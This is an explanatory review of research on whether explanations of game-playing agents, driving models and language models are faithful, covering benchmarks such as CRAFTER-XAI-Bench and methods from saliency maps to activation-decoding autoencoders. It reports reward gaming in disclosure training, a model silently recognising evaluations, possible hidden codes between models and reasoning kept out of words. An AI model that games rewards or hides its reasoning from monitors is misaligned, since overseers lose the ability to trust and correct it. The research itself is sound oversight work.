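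The objection matters more because some explanations have been misleading. Before the tests with altered opponents, saliency maps of neural Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. This suggested to Delfosse and colleagues that the agents had sound reasons for their moves, since a good player would attend to all three. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as an influence on the agents, but they didn't show how the agents used it. An agent might be aiming away from the opponent or using the opponent to locate the ball, and the map would look the same in both cases.

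In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how papers used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned some of these explanations into hypotheses and tested them by editing Atari games. They concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting ideas about an agent but should not count as explanations of it.

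The Ms. Pacman study suggests that saliency maps can mislead people about an agent's goal. For each of the four goals, the most common answer among participants who had seen a map was wrong. For the agent trying to lose a life, the most common answer, with 37 out of 100 choices, was that its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think this happens when people and the network disagree about which parts of the image matter for a goal.

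## How is faithfulness tested, and how do explanations score?

Towers and colleagues tested explanations of Ms. Pacman agents by asking people to name each agent's goal. Other researchers ask for predictions of what an agent will do in a new situation, or they change the situation and run the agent again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) combined these two methods and found that fluent explanations of a game-playing agent mostly led to wrong predictions.

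### Asking a reader to predict

Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the policy does in new states. The reader may be a person or a language model. Because readers can often predict correctly without any help, a careful test asks them twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions, sets out the two phases like this:

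first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

P is the reader, x is the original input, y is the model's output for x, x′ is the new input, and e is the explanation. The two phases differ only in the explanation, so the change in accuracy measures the explanation's effect.

In the original state, the GetOut agent that follows a lamp has both the key and the lamp on its right. In the new state, the key has moved to the left, so most readers would expect the agent to go left. The explanation "it goes right because the key is on its right" leaves that wrong prediction in place, while "it walks towards the lamp" corrects it. If a reader predicts 12 of 20 new states correctly without an explanation and 17 with one, accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, and only that gain of 25 percentage points should be credited to the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict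 Model Behavior?* (2026) also asks for predictions both without and with the explanation, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues asked only once, with the explanation.

A reader who is already right 95% of the time without an explanation can gain at most five percentage points from one. Mayne and colleagues therefore use a normalized gain, which should still separate good explanations from bad ones as models improve. They found that every language model they tested helped readers by explaining its own answers.

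The result can depend on who reads the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the readers were five language models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Explanations from two other language models did not help them. After those two models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak readers but left the strong ones worse off than with no explanation. The trained models' confident, specific statements about what would change their answers were often wrong. The paper suggests that different tasks may explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

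The choice of new states matters just as much. If the key and the lamp are on the same side in all of them, the false explanation about the key gets a perfect score, so the test is evidence only that the explanation predicts the agent's actions. The test can provide evidence about whether those actions depend on the stated reason only if some of the new states separate that reason from the features that usually occur with it.

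### Asking the policy itself

State editing tests faithfulness without a reader. Software follows an instruction such as "move the key to the left" and runs the policy on the edited state. If only the key moved and the agent now acts differently, its original action depended on where the key was. A counterfactual search, like the one Love and colleagues used for behaviour trees, instead looks for a small edit that changes the action, and accepts an edit only after running the policy on it to confirm that the action changes.

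Both procedures give direct evidence of dependence, but only for the states tested. They can also miss a real effect if only the most likely action is compared. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of "right" from 0.9 to 0.6, "right" is still the most likely action, so the comparison shows no change. Neither procedure can support a claim about how a policy computes its actions, since two policies with different internal computations can respond identically to every edit.

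### Three agents in one game

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers materials such as wood and stone, makes tools, fights monsters and sometimes has to sleep. For their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, Kim and colleagues used three policies trained with different rewards, which they call diamond, hoarder and pacifist.

The test needed several policies because a language model already knows how people play such games and can give a sensible reason for nearly any move. In the search-and-rescue experiments, for example, GPT-4 took almost every agent for a rescuer. The same explanation can't be right for all three policies, because they act for different reasons. In one example from the paper, two policies choose the same action in the same state but have learned different decision rules, so an explanation that fits both equally well misses that difference.

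The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each of which pairs a moment from one policy's game with a user's question:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | What will the agent do next? |
| Why | 10 | Why does it make a pickaxe and not a sword? |
| What if | 11 | Would it act differently with an empty inventory? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When would it attack a monster? |

The language model Qwen3-32B reads each answer and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a claim from the answer, an edit to the game state that would test the claim, and the action the policy should take after the edit. For example, the edit might turn one map square into grass and put six pieces of wood in the inventory, with a step to the left as the expected action. The software then makes the edit and runs the policy. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that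 match what the policy does. Each method is tested on 615 predictions, from three runs of 41 scenarios with five predictions each. The standard version of Crafter has 17 actions, so picking one at random would be right about 6% of the time.

### One claim under test

In FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, a language model drafts an explanation and then checks it. To write the draft, the language model plans which tools to use and calls them. Some of these tools, such as SHAP, can mislead it. For the check, it can use only state editing and counterfactual search. It splits the draft into separate claims and may make up to three tool calls to test each one. It is instructed to specify, before testing a claim, what the policy should do if the claim is true and what would count against it. It then marks each claim as supported, partially supported, falsified or inconclusive, and writes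 the final answer.

In an invented example, a user asks why the hoarder policy collects wood, and the draft explanation is that it wants to make a stone pickaxe. The first edit puts a stone pickaxe in the inventory. If the explanation is right, the agent should lose its reason for collecting wood, but it still walks to the nearest tree. This is weak evidence on its own, since the agent might also be collecting wood for a sword. The second edit removes the pickaxe and gives the agent a table and all the materials it needs to make a stone pickaxe. If the explanation is right, the agent should now make the pickaxe, but it walks to the tree instead.

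FAX would mark the claim as falsified and leave it out. The final answer could report that the agent kept collecting wood both when it had a stone pickaxe and when it could have made one. This is true of the policy in those states, but it is less than the user asked for because it rules out one reason without supplying another.

In the example Kim and colleagues print, the draft combined claims inferred from SHAP scores with claims based on the language model's general knowledge of the game. The final answer dropped the claims that state editing failed to support.

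### The scores

The table shows each method's faithfulness with each of two language models as the evaluator, and how many tokens (word fragments that language models process) the method used per question.

| Method | Faithfulness, Qwen3-32B evaluating | Faithfulness, Qwen3-8B evaluating | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 506 |
| Language model using tools as it likes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5,958 |
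| FAX without the check | 0.17 | 0.16 | 14,855 |
| Output of the tools, shown directly | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 | 38,663 |

The language model without tools scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness, meaning that about six out of seven predictions based on its explanations were wrong. FAX did much better than the strongest alternative, which scored 0.20 and simply showed the output of the tools, but more than half of the predictions based on FAX's answers were still wrong. FAX did best on "why" questions (0.54) and worst on questions about when the agent would do something (0.35).

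The benchmark also measures informativeness. FAX and its unchecked drafts both scored 0.90, even though one set of explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time and the other 17%. The score reflects a form of plausibility, because the judge is instructed to ignore whether an explanation is correct and to rate how confident a user would feel about predicting the agent.

A November revision of the paper tests whether any second look at a draft would have improved it. The same drafts were given the full check, revised by the language model through reflection without tools, or left alone. Reflection scored 0.18, the same as no revision, and the full check scored 0.40. (The full check scored 0.46 in the main results, but the evaluator generates new predictions each time, so scores vary between evaluations.) The full check beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and lost in 4. The gain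 therefore came from running the policy. Rereading could not reveal the language model's mistakes, because the draft was already consistent with all of the model's assumptions about the game.

### When general knowledge is enough

Kim and colleagues also tried FAX on ordinary classifiers that predicted diabetes, credit risk and whether a defendant would reoffend. These classifiers had only two possible outputs, so a random explanation would score 0.5. FAX scored 0.70, and a language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74. The check made no real difference either, since the workflow scored 0.71 without it.

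The classifiers had apparently learned roughly what people would expect, so general knowledge was enough to predict them. The researchers then removed the feature that best matched common expectations and retrained each classifier. The average score of the language model without access fell to 0.60, while FAX scored 0.71. The language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 for reoffending, which is worse than guessing, but rose for diabetes. High simulatability may therefore show only that the model is predictable. The two-phase protocol would have revealed this, because the reader would already have done well in the first phase.

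### Is the benchmark fair to the other methods?

FAX and the benchmark both edit the same state, FAX to check its claims and the benchmark to score them. If an answer includes the result of an edit, such as the agent moving left, the evaluator can turn that result into a prediction that is almost certain to be correct. Some of FAX's lead could come from this overlap.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues defend their reliance on state editing. Running a policy on an edited state shows exactly which action it takes there, whereas SHAP scores and surrogates only approximate the decision. That is a good reason to use state editing both to write explanations and to test them, but the same tool is still used for both. Access to it can't fully explain the differences in score, however, because the language model with free use of the tools could also edit states and scored only 0.18. Kim and colleagues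 have released the policies and all the explanations and scores, so anyone could rescore the answers after removing predictions that merely restate an edit. A test on states from other games the policies played would be better still.

Each explanation also faces its own set of five predictions, and some sets may be easier than others. If the explanation is only that the agent is heading left for some wood, the evaluator might change something irrelevant on the other side of the map and predict another step left. If the explanation also covers what the wood is for, the evaluator is more likely to make edits that could refute it. FAX probably didn't win by giving vague explanations, given its high informativeness. But a fairer comparison would use the same edited states for every method and have the evaluator predict the action with and without each explanation.

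Kim and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix that the evaluator makes mistakes. It may fail to reason through a complicated state, propose an invalid edit or rely on its own expectations. They therefore repeated the scoring with the smaller Qwen3-8B. FAX still came first, but its lead over the next best method shrank from 0.26 to 0.11, and the two evaluators agreed only moderately. Both evaluators belong to the same family of models, and the larger one also wrote the explanations. Much stronger models exist, and a person might do better or worse than either evaluator. The ranking of the methods is therefore better established than the figure of 0.46.

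### What an edited state can show

One of the benchmark's questions is whether the agent would make a wood pickaxe again if its old one disappeared. In the standard game, tools never disappear, and a player needs a wood pickaxe to mine the stone for a stone pickaxe. Deleting the wood pickaxe of an agent that has both therefore creates a state that cannot occur in the game. The policy will still choose an action in that state, and that action is the correct answer to the question. But it may explain little about why the agent behaves as it does in states that do occur.

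Kim and colleagues reply that impossible states, invalid edits and edits that change several meaningful things at once should count as inconclusive. This is sensible, but the language model that does the checking may not recognize such cases. Excluding every unfamiliar state would also rule out useful tests. The lazy opponent in Pong was unfamiliar to the agents, and it revealed their dependence on the opponent's paddle.

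Their definition of an "inherently faithful" tool requires that running the policy can settle a claim, but not that the tool fully explain the policy's internal mechanism. They also write that a successful counterfactual proves neither a unique cause nor a rule that holds everywhere. Their benchmark's faithfulness score therefore mixes prediction and dependence, and an answer could score 1.0 while describing steps that the policy never carries out.

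### Two fair tests, opposite verdicts

Even for dependence alone, there is more than one reasonable test. Shanklin and colleagues compare measures for explanations that pick out certain features as the reason for an output. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave. For an explanation that names a set of features R, two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R).

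A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real reason should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because the real reason alone should keep the score up.

A hypothetical GetOut agent is attracted to both the key and the lamp, and it hesitates when an enemy is ahead. The key and the lamp are now on the right, the path is clear, and the agent goes right with probability 0.9. One explanation for this move names the key, and another names the clear path. The probabilities after each edit are invented.

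| Edit | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Take away the key | 0.9 |
| Put an enemy in the path | 0.5 |
| Keep only the key (no lamp, enemy in the path) | 0.4 |
| Keep only the clear path (no key, no lamp) | 0.1 |

The key has a comprehensiveness of 0, because the lamp attracts the agent just as well, and the clear path has 0.4, so the clear path is the better explanation by that measure. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the key scores 0.5 and the clear path 0.8, so the key is the better explanation. Both results are valid because the two measures test different readings of "it went right because of the key".

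Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three measures. The third measure, infidelity, applies to attributions, which give every feature a number. It is the average squared error when those numbers are used to predict changes in the model's score. In their example the model's score is 20, and removing the four features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

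| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution in the first row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But it is the worst of the three at identifying which two features are enough. Keeping only its top two features lowers the score from 20 to 1, because feature 1 contributes to the score mostly in combination with features 3 and 4.

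According to Shanklin and colleagues, the right measure depends on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But the applicant could lower the score most by fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use, and the notice includes neither. Whether the notice is good depends on whether it is meant to divide up responsibility for the score or to help the applicant lower it.

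Their analysis covers attributions and selected features, not free text, but sentences are at least as ambiguous. In CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, the evaluator picks one interpretation each time it turns a sentence into a prediction. Given "it went right because of the key", the evaluator might remove the key and predict a different action, or add an enemy and predict the same one. The invented agent would fail the first test, and it would pass the second only if "right" remained its most likely action. The score therefore depends partly on which test the evaluator chooses.

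### Machines whose workings are known

Testing whether an explanation describes a model's internal steps correctly requires already knowing those steps. Researchers know them for short rule lists and small decision trees, but not for the large networks that most need explaining. The simple models are practically their own explanations, so an explanation method has little room for error.

To study this problem in neuroscience, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the field's standard methods in 2017 to the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor whose design is completely known. Even with perfect data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not show how the chip is organized.

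A close relative of that chip runs the Atari 2600, the console used for most of the games in the experiments with rule-based agents. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the whole console in software so that researchers can test modern explanation methods on it. They wrote two independent versions, and both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tried.

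The difficulty was that many explanation methods need gradients, and a computer chip has none. It reads one memory cell or another and either jumps to a new instruction or doesn't, with nothing in between. Maier and colleagues therefore pair each hard decision with a smooth approximation:

value = soft + stop(hard − soft).

When the console runs, the two soft terms cancel and leave exactly the hard value. When the software computes gradients, "stop" makes it treat the bracket as a constant, so the gradient comes from the soft value alone. For example, if the chip jumps (hard = 1) and the approximation gives 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, but the gradient is that of the approximation. This substitute is needed because the real machine has no useful gradient.

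A test with Space Invaders shows why a known mechanism is useful. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the game stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the simplest way of computing gradients gives zero for the joystick's effect on the screen. An explanation based on that gradient would wrongly treat the joystick as having no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the jumps between whole-number positions with smooth transitions, the entire gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The gradient from the cannon's movement back to the joystick was correctly +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

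Someone who didn't know the wiring couldn't have told from the gradients alone which of the two answers to believe. Researchers who explain trained agents are in that position. According to Maier and colleagues, an influential 2018 study of saliency maps for Atari agents verified its maps in only one experiment, where the researchers had planted the important feature themselves. Another study compared its maps with people's eye movements, which don't show what the network computes.

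The rebuilt console does not yet fill this gap for policies. Maier and colleagues state that it is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods and that they have not studied a trained agent. They have complete knowledge only of the game, which could be used to check the part of an explanation that concerns the game, such as whether moving the paddle up returned the ball. It could also expose methods that give wrong answers about a complex system, as the simplest gradient did. But a policy network connected to the console would be as opaque as before.

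To check explanations of a policy's internal steps, researchers would need a policy whose steps are already known. The simple hand-written agents in the search-and-rescue experiments were enough to show that GPT-4 invented goals. Trained rules such as NUDGE's could be used for the same kind of test if the explanation method saw only their inputs and outputs. If a method failed to recover those rules, there would be little reason to trust its explanations of a neural network. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on networks, because a network trained on the same game may compute its actions in a way that resembles neither rules nor a program.

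## Does an agent that reasons in words act on those words?

A language model can also be an agent. If it plays GetOut, it might receive a description of the scene, write "The key is on my right and I don't have it yet, so I should go right", and then output the action "right". In the search-and-rescue experiments, GPT-4 explained the actions of other programs, but here the same network writes the explanation and chooses the action, so the text looks like a record of the decision.

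A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from everything before it, including its own earlier output. Reasoning written before an action can therefore influence it. A justification written afterward cannot have caused the action, although it may still report the cause correctly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness, where a decision depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where an explanation reflects how the model decided.

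Reasoning written before an action may still have no effect on it. The description of the scene is still in the input when the model picks its action, so the network can base the action on that description without using the reasoning. An agent that follows the lamp could write a sensible paragraph about the key and then walk to the lamp.

### Speaking or staying silent

In *Why2Speak*, Shreya Mendi and Brinnae Bent study an assistant that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak. It might reason that the group has accepted a wrong deadline and that it should correct the mistake. The dataset has about 173,000 decision points from synthetic conversations, and speaking is the right choice at roughly 13% of them. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can either reason first or decide immediately, so Mendi and Bent could compare the two modes without changing its weights. They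 also trained a version on the decisions alone.

| Model | Mode | Spoke when silence was right | Stayed silent when speaking was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Decides immediately | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original | Reasons first | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions | Decides immediately | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions | Reasons first | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the original model speaks almost every time. The version trained on decisions does best overall, but it produces no reasoning to read. When it has to reason first, it interrupts more than twice as often, so its written reasoning comes from a different and worse policy than the one it follows when deciding immediately. The figures in the last column are rough because they imply that speaking was right in only 38 of the 400 test cases.

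### Cutting the reasoning short

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Mendi and Bent had the original model decide after its complete reasoning, after only the first half, and after neutral filler text. Stopping halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions. Filler changed 40.3%, nearly always from silence to speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason at all. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format of the reasoning rather than from losing its content, so the 27.7% alone doesn't show that the model relied heavily on the missing half.

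Mendi and Bent take the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two figures as evidence that the content has a modest effect. Keeping the first half of the reasoning would change 126 fewer decisions in 1,000 than filler would. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing half of a real argument with filler still doesn't prove that the meaning of the text affected the decision. Half an argument looks much more like the model's usual output than filler does, and may disturb the model less for that reason alone. Reasoning about a different conversation would be a stricter control, since it has the usual form but the wrong content. Each written token also gives the network another round of computation before it produces a decision, and that computation could be unrelated to the words.

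An action can also depend on only one sentence of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so I should stay silent", the model may copy that conclusion. Changing that sentence would then change the action, but this wouldn't show that the earlier reasons led to the conclusion. A better test would be to change one of the reasons, let the model rewrite everything after it, and see whether it reaches a different conclusion.

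### When the decision becomes readable

Mendi and Bent also used linear probes to look for the decision inside the network. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce. They fitted the weights so that the sum predicts whether the model will speak. The probe's score, AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random case of speaking above a random case of silence, so guessing gives 0.5.

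Before the original model began to reason, the probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976, so the reasoning doesn't seem to be a justification for a decision the network had already reached. In the version trained on decisions, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything.

The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning and jumped only at the end. The decision may form there, but the model may also be writing down its conclusion at that point, in which case the probe could pick it up from the text. These scores come from three-line extracts, but with complete conversations the probe found a modest signal before the reasoning started. A probe shows only that the activations contain information about the decision, not that the network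 uses this information to act.

### Was the stated reason there beforehand?

Each conversation in the dataset calls for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Mendi and Bent had GPT-5 identify which kind the model gave as its reason, then compared this with what a probe found in the activations. The most informative cases are those where the stated kind is wrong, because there the probe can match the stated kind or the correct one, but not both. The original model had 89 of them:

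| When the probe was applied | Matched the stated kind | Matched the correct kind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 26% | 35% |
| After the reasoning | 40% | 20% |

The second row does not establish that the model states its real reason, because by then the network has processed its own explanation and the probe may just be recovering what the model wrote. Before the reasoning, when there was no explanation to recover, the probe matched the stated kind of reason only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The categories are also unreliable, since two people who sorted 120 explanations into them agreed on only 38%.

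The model may well work out its reason while writing. There would then be no earlier internal reason to compare with the written one, though the written reason could still be faithful.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

One might hope to make the model rely on its reasoning by rewarding it for doing so. Mendi and Bent tried this with the reward

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if the complete reasoning leads to a different decision from the truncated reasoning. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if the second half of the reasoning changed it and 1 if it didn't.

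The bonus brought no measurable gain. The difference between filler and truncation was 0.126 before training. It was 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 in three runs with the bonus, and 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions. The runs vary so much that comparing one of each kind could have suggested that the bonus raised the difference, lowered it or left it unchanged.

The reward has the same flaw as the test without filler. The model can earn the bonus without relying more on its reasons, by becoming sensitive to any interruption or perhaps by saving its conclusion for the last sentence. After training with the bonus, the stated kind of contribution was correct 47% of the time, up from 38%. The explanations therefore described the conversation more accurately, but this doesn't show that they described the model more accurately.

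### Cars that state their reasons

Some driving models take camera images, write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then output a trajectory, the car's planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) edited these sentences in four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. One kind of edit replaced the decision to stop with a statement that the path was clear. Another inserted a real decision from a different scene, so the text kept its usual form.

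They also had a better control than filler. For each scene they tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = (shift after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase).

The shift is the distance between the new trajectory and the one the model produces from its own words. Suppose reversing the decision shifts the trajectory by 50 centimetres, and rewording the decision without changing its meaning shifts it by 40. Only the 10-centimetre difference would count as an effect of meaning, although the reversal alone would have suggested a much larger one.

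Across different model designs and both benchmarks, changing the meaning of the stated reasons moved the trajectories only a little compared with blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasons are weakly coupled to the driving. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, though, because it removes everything the model can see. The edits also contradict the images. If the text states that the path is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, a good driving model should go by the cameras. The text and the image may also each be enough to make the model stop, in which case changing only one would not reveal the text's influence. The results are still evidence against treating the written sentence as the whole cause of the manoeuvre.

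A model's design can also limit how its words affect its actions. ORION's planner receives an internal vector instead of the written text, so the words can affect the path only by changing that vector.

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead. They removed the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and let the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. For example, a model might say that it is stopping for a pedestrian. If its reasoning no longer mentions the pedestrian after the edit but the car still stops, that would be strong evidence against the original explanation, unless the scene contained another reason to stop.

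A driving model may also detect a hazard without responding to it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) separates two explanations for a failure to respond: the network may not represent the hazard, or it may represent the hazard without using it to plan the path. If the network represents a pedestrian but plans the same path as it would without one, "there is a pedestrian ahead" accurately reports what it detected but is false as an explanation of how it drives. In earlier work that the paper reviews, planners barely reacted when researchers badly degraded their images but reacted strongly to changes in the car's recorded speed, which suggests that recorded speed may control the path instead.

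Training on written reasoning can also change how a model drives, even if the model doesn't use that reasoning to make decisions. Long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that a faster model may still drive better because it was trained on written reasoning, but that the reasoning may no longer be faithful to its decisions. The reasoning would then be like the rules that Ye and colleagues used only for pretraining.

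### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues study explanations that a model gives after its answer. They insert text into a question and check whether the answer changes. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan's motive is to help or to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the word "secretly" if adding it switches the answer to taking credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

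Their metric, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. For yes-or-no quantities it can be written as

φ = (a·d − b·c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a counts influential insertions that the explanation mentions, b influential ones it omits, c harmless ones it mentions and d harmless ones it omits. If a model mentions 80 of 100 influential insertions and 20 of 100 harmless ones, φ is (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 10,000, or 0.60. Mentioning every insertion earns no credit, and neither does mentioning none.

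Cheah and colleagues first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Some insertions were random words, and others were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", which always favoured a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B became fairly good at recognising these influences, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 for the two kinds of insertion, but it still failed to mention them in its explanations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when an explanation mentioned an insertion that had influenced the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The table gives Phi-CCT before and after this training.

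| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

The improvement is large on familiar tasks. Only Qwen3-8B with hints kept its full improvement on new tasks, though Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. With random words, both models scored below 0.1 on new tasks.

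They also report some transfer between kinds of insertion, with a Llama model trained on random words scoring 0.178 when tested on hints. They suggest, based on this score, that the model had partly learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But their results table gives 0.178 for a model trained on hints and tested on random words. For the model trained on random words and tested on hints, the table gives 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training.

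### Learning the test

A model could produce the pattern in the table without self-knowledge. The hints always favour a wrong answer, so when a model gives the hinted answer, the hint probably changed its answer. The model could therefore score well by mentioning the hint whenever it matches the answer just given. This would require only reading the question and the answer, with no information about how the model decided, and it would work on new tasks too. Random words don't provide this clue, and with them the improvement almost disappeared on new tasks. Cheah and colleagues didn't test this possibility. Using hints that favour the answer the model would have given anyway would distinguish it from self-knowledge.

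The software that detects mentions also looks only for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation can pass without acknowledging the word's effect. In one example, inserting "tutorially" into option B leads Llama to switch from B to option A (that Remy needs to make sure some directions are accurate). The trained model's explanation is that Remy would want to continue without worrying whether the directions are accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. This earns the full reward because the word appears, although the explanation doesn't attribute the switch to the word and contradicts the answer it is meant to justify.

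Cheah and colleagues also checked whether the trained models gamed the reward in two other ways, by copying more of the question into their explanations or by writing shorter ones. The models did not copy more, but their explanations were shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name a harmless word, but it can also leave out information that a reader needs.

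The training has another weakness, which they point out. They used the original model to determine which insertions were influential and kept these labels while the model changed. An insertion that used to change the answer may no longer do so. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels, not from better disclosure.

### Translating internal activity into text

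A model's own explanation contains only what the model writes. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have tried to turn the activations themselves into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models for this. One receives an activation vector, a long list of numbers from inside the network under study, and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

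activation → description → reconstructed activation.

Training rewards the pair for a reconstruction close to the original activation, so omitting something important from the description should make the reconstruction less accurate. The description is therefore tied to the network's activations, unlike a rationale written from the state and the action.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated without mentioning it in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this finding with independent methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in three Claude models.

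They acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful descriptions. In principle, the two models could develop a code in which a phrase stands for something other than its ordinary meaning, much as GRAIL's predicates could have swapped left and right. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a reader would be misled. Such a code is probably less likely because both models start as copies of the network under study, and so begin with the same ordinary language. A description could also contain false details that barely affect the reconstruction.

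Another method, the Jacobian lens, produces individual words instead of whole descriptions. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how a small change in each number in one set affects each number in another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to read concepts from a network's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate table to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If a question asks for the capital of the country where a river rises, one such step might be the country's name. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

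Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Such a model's written reasoning could be accurate and still omit most of its computation. Lindsey argues that this ability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

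Even an accurate translation would show only what the network represents. If a description of the GetOut agent's activations mentions a key on the right, the agent may still be following the lamp. To test this, a researcher could edit the description to put the key on the left, have the second model turn the edited description back into an activation, insert that activation into the network and see whether the agent now goes left.
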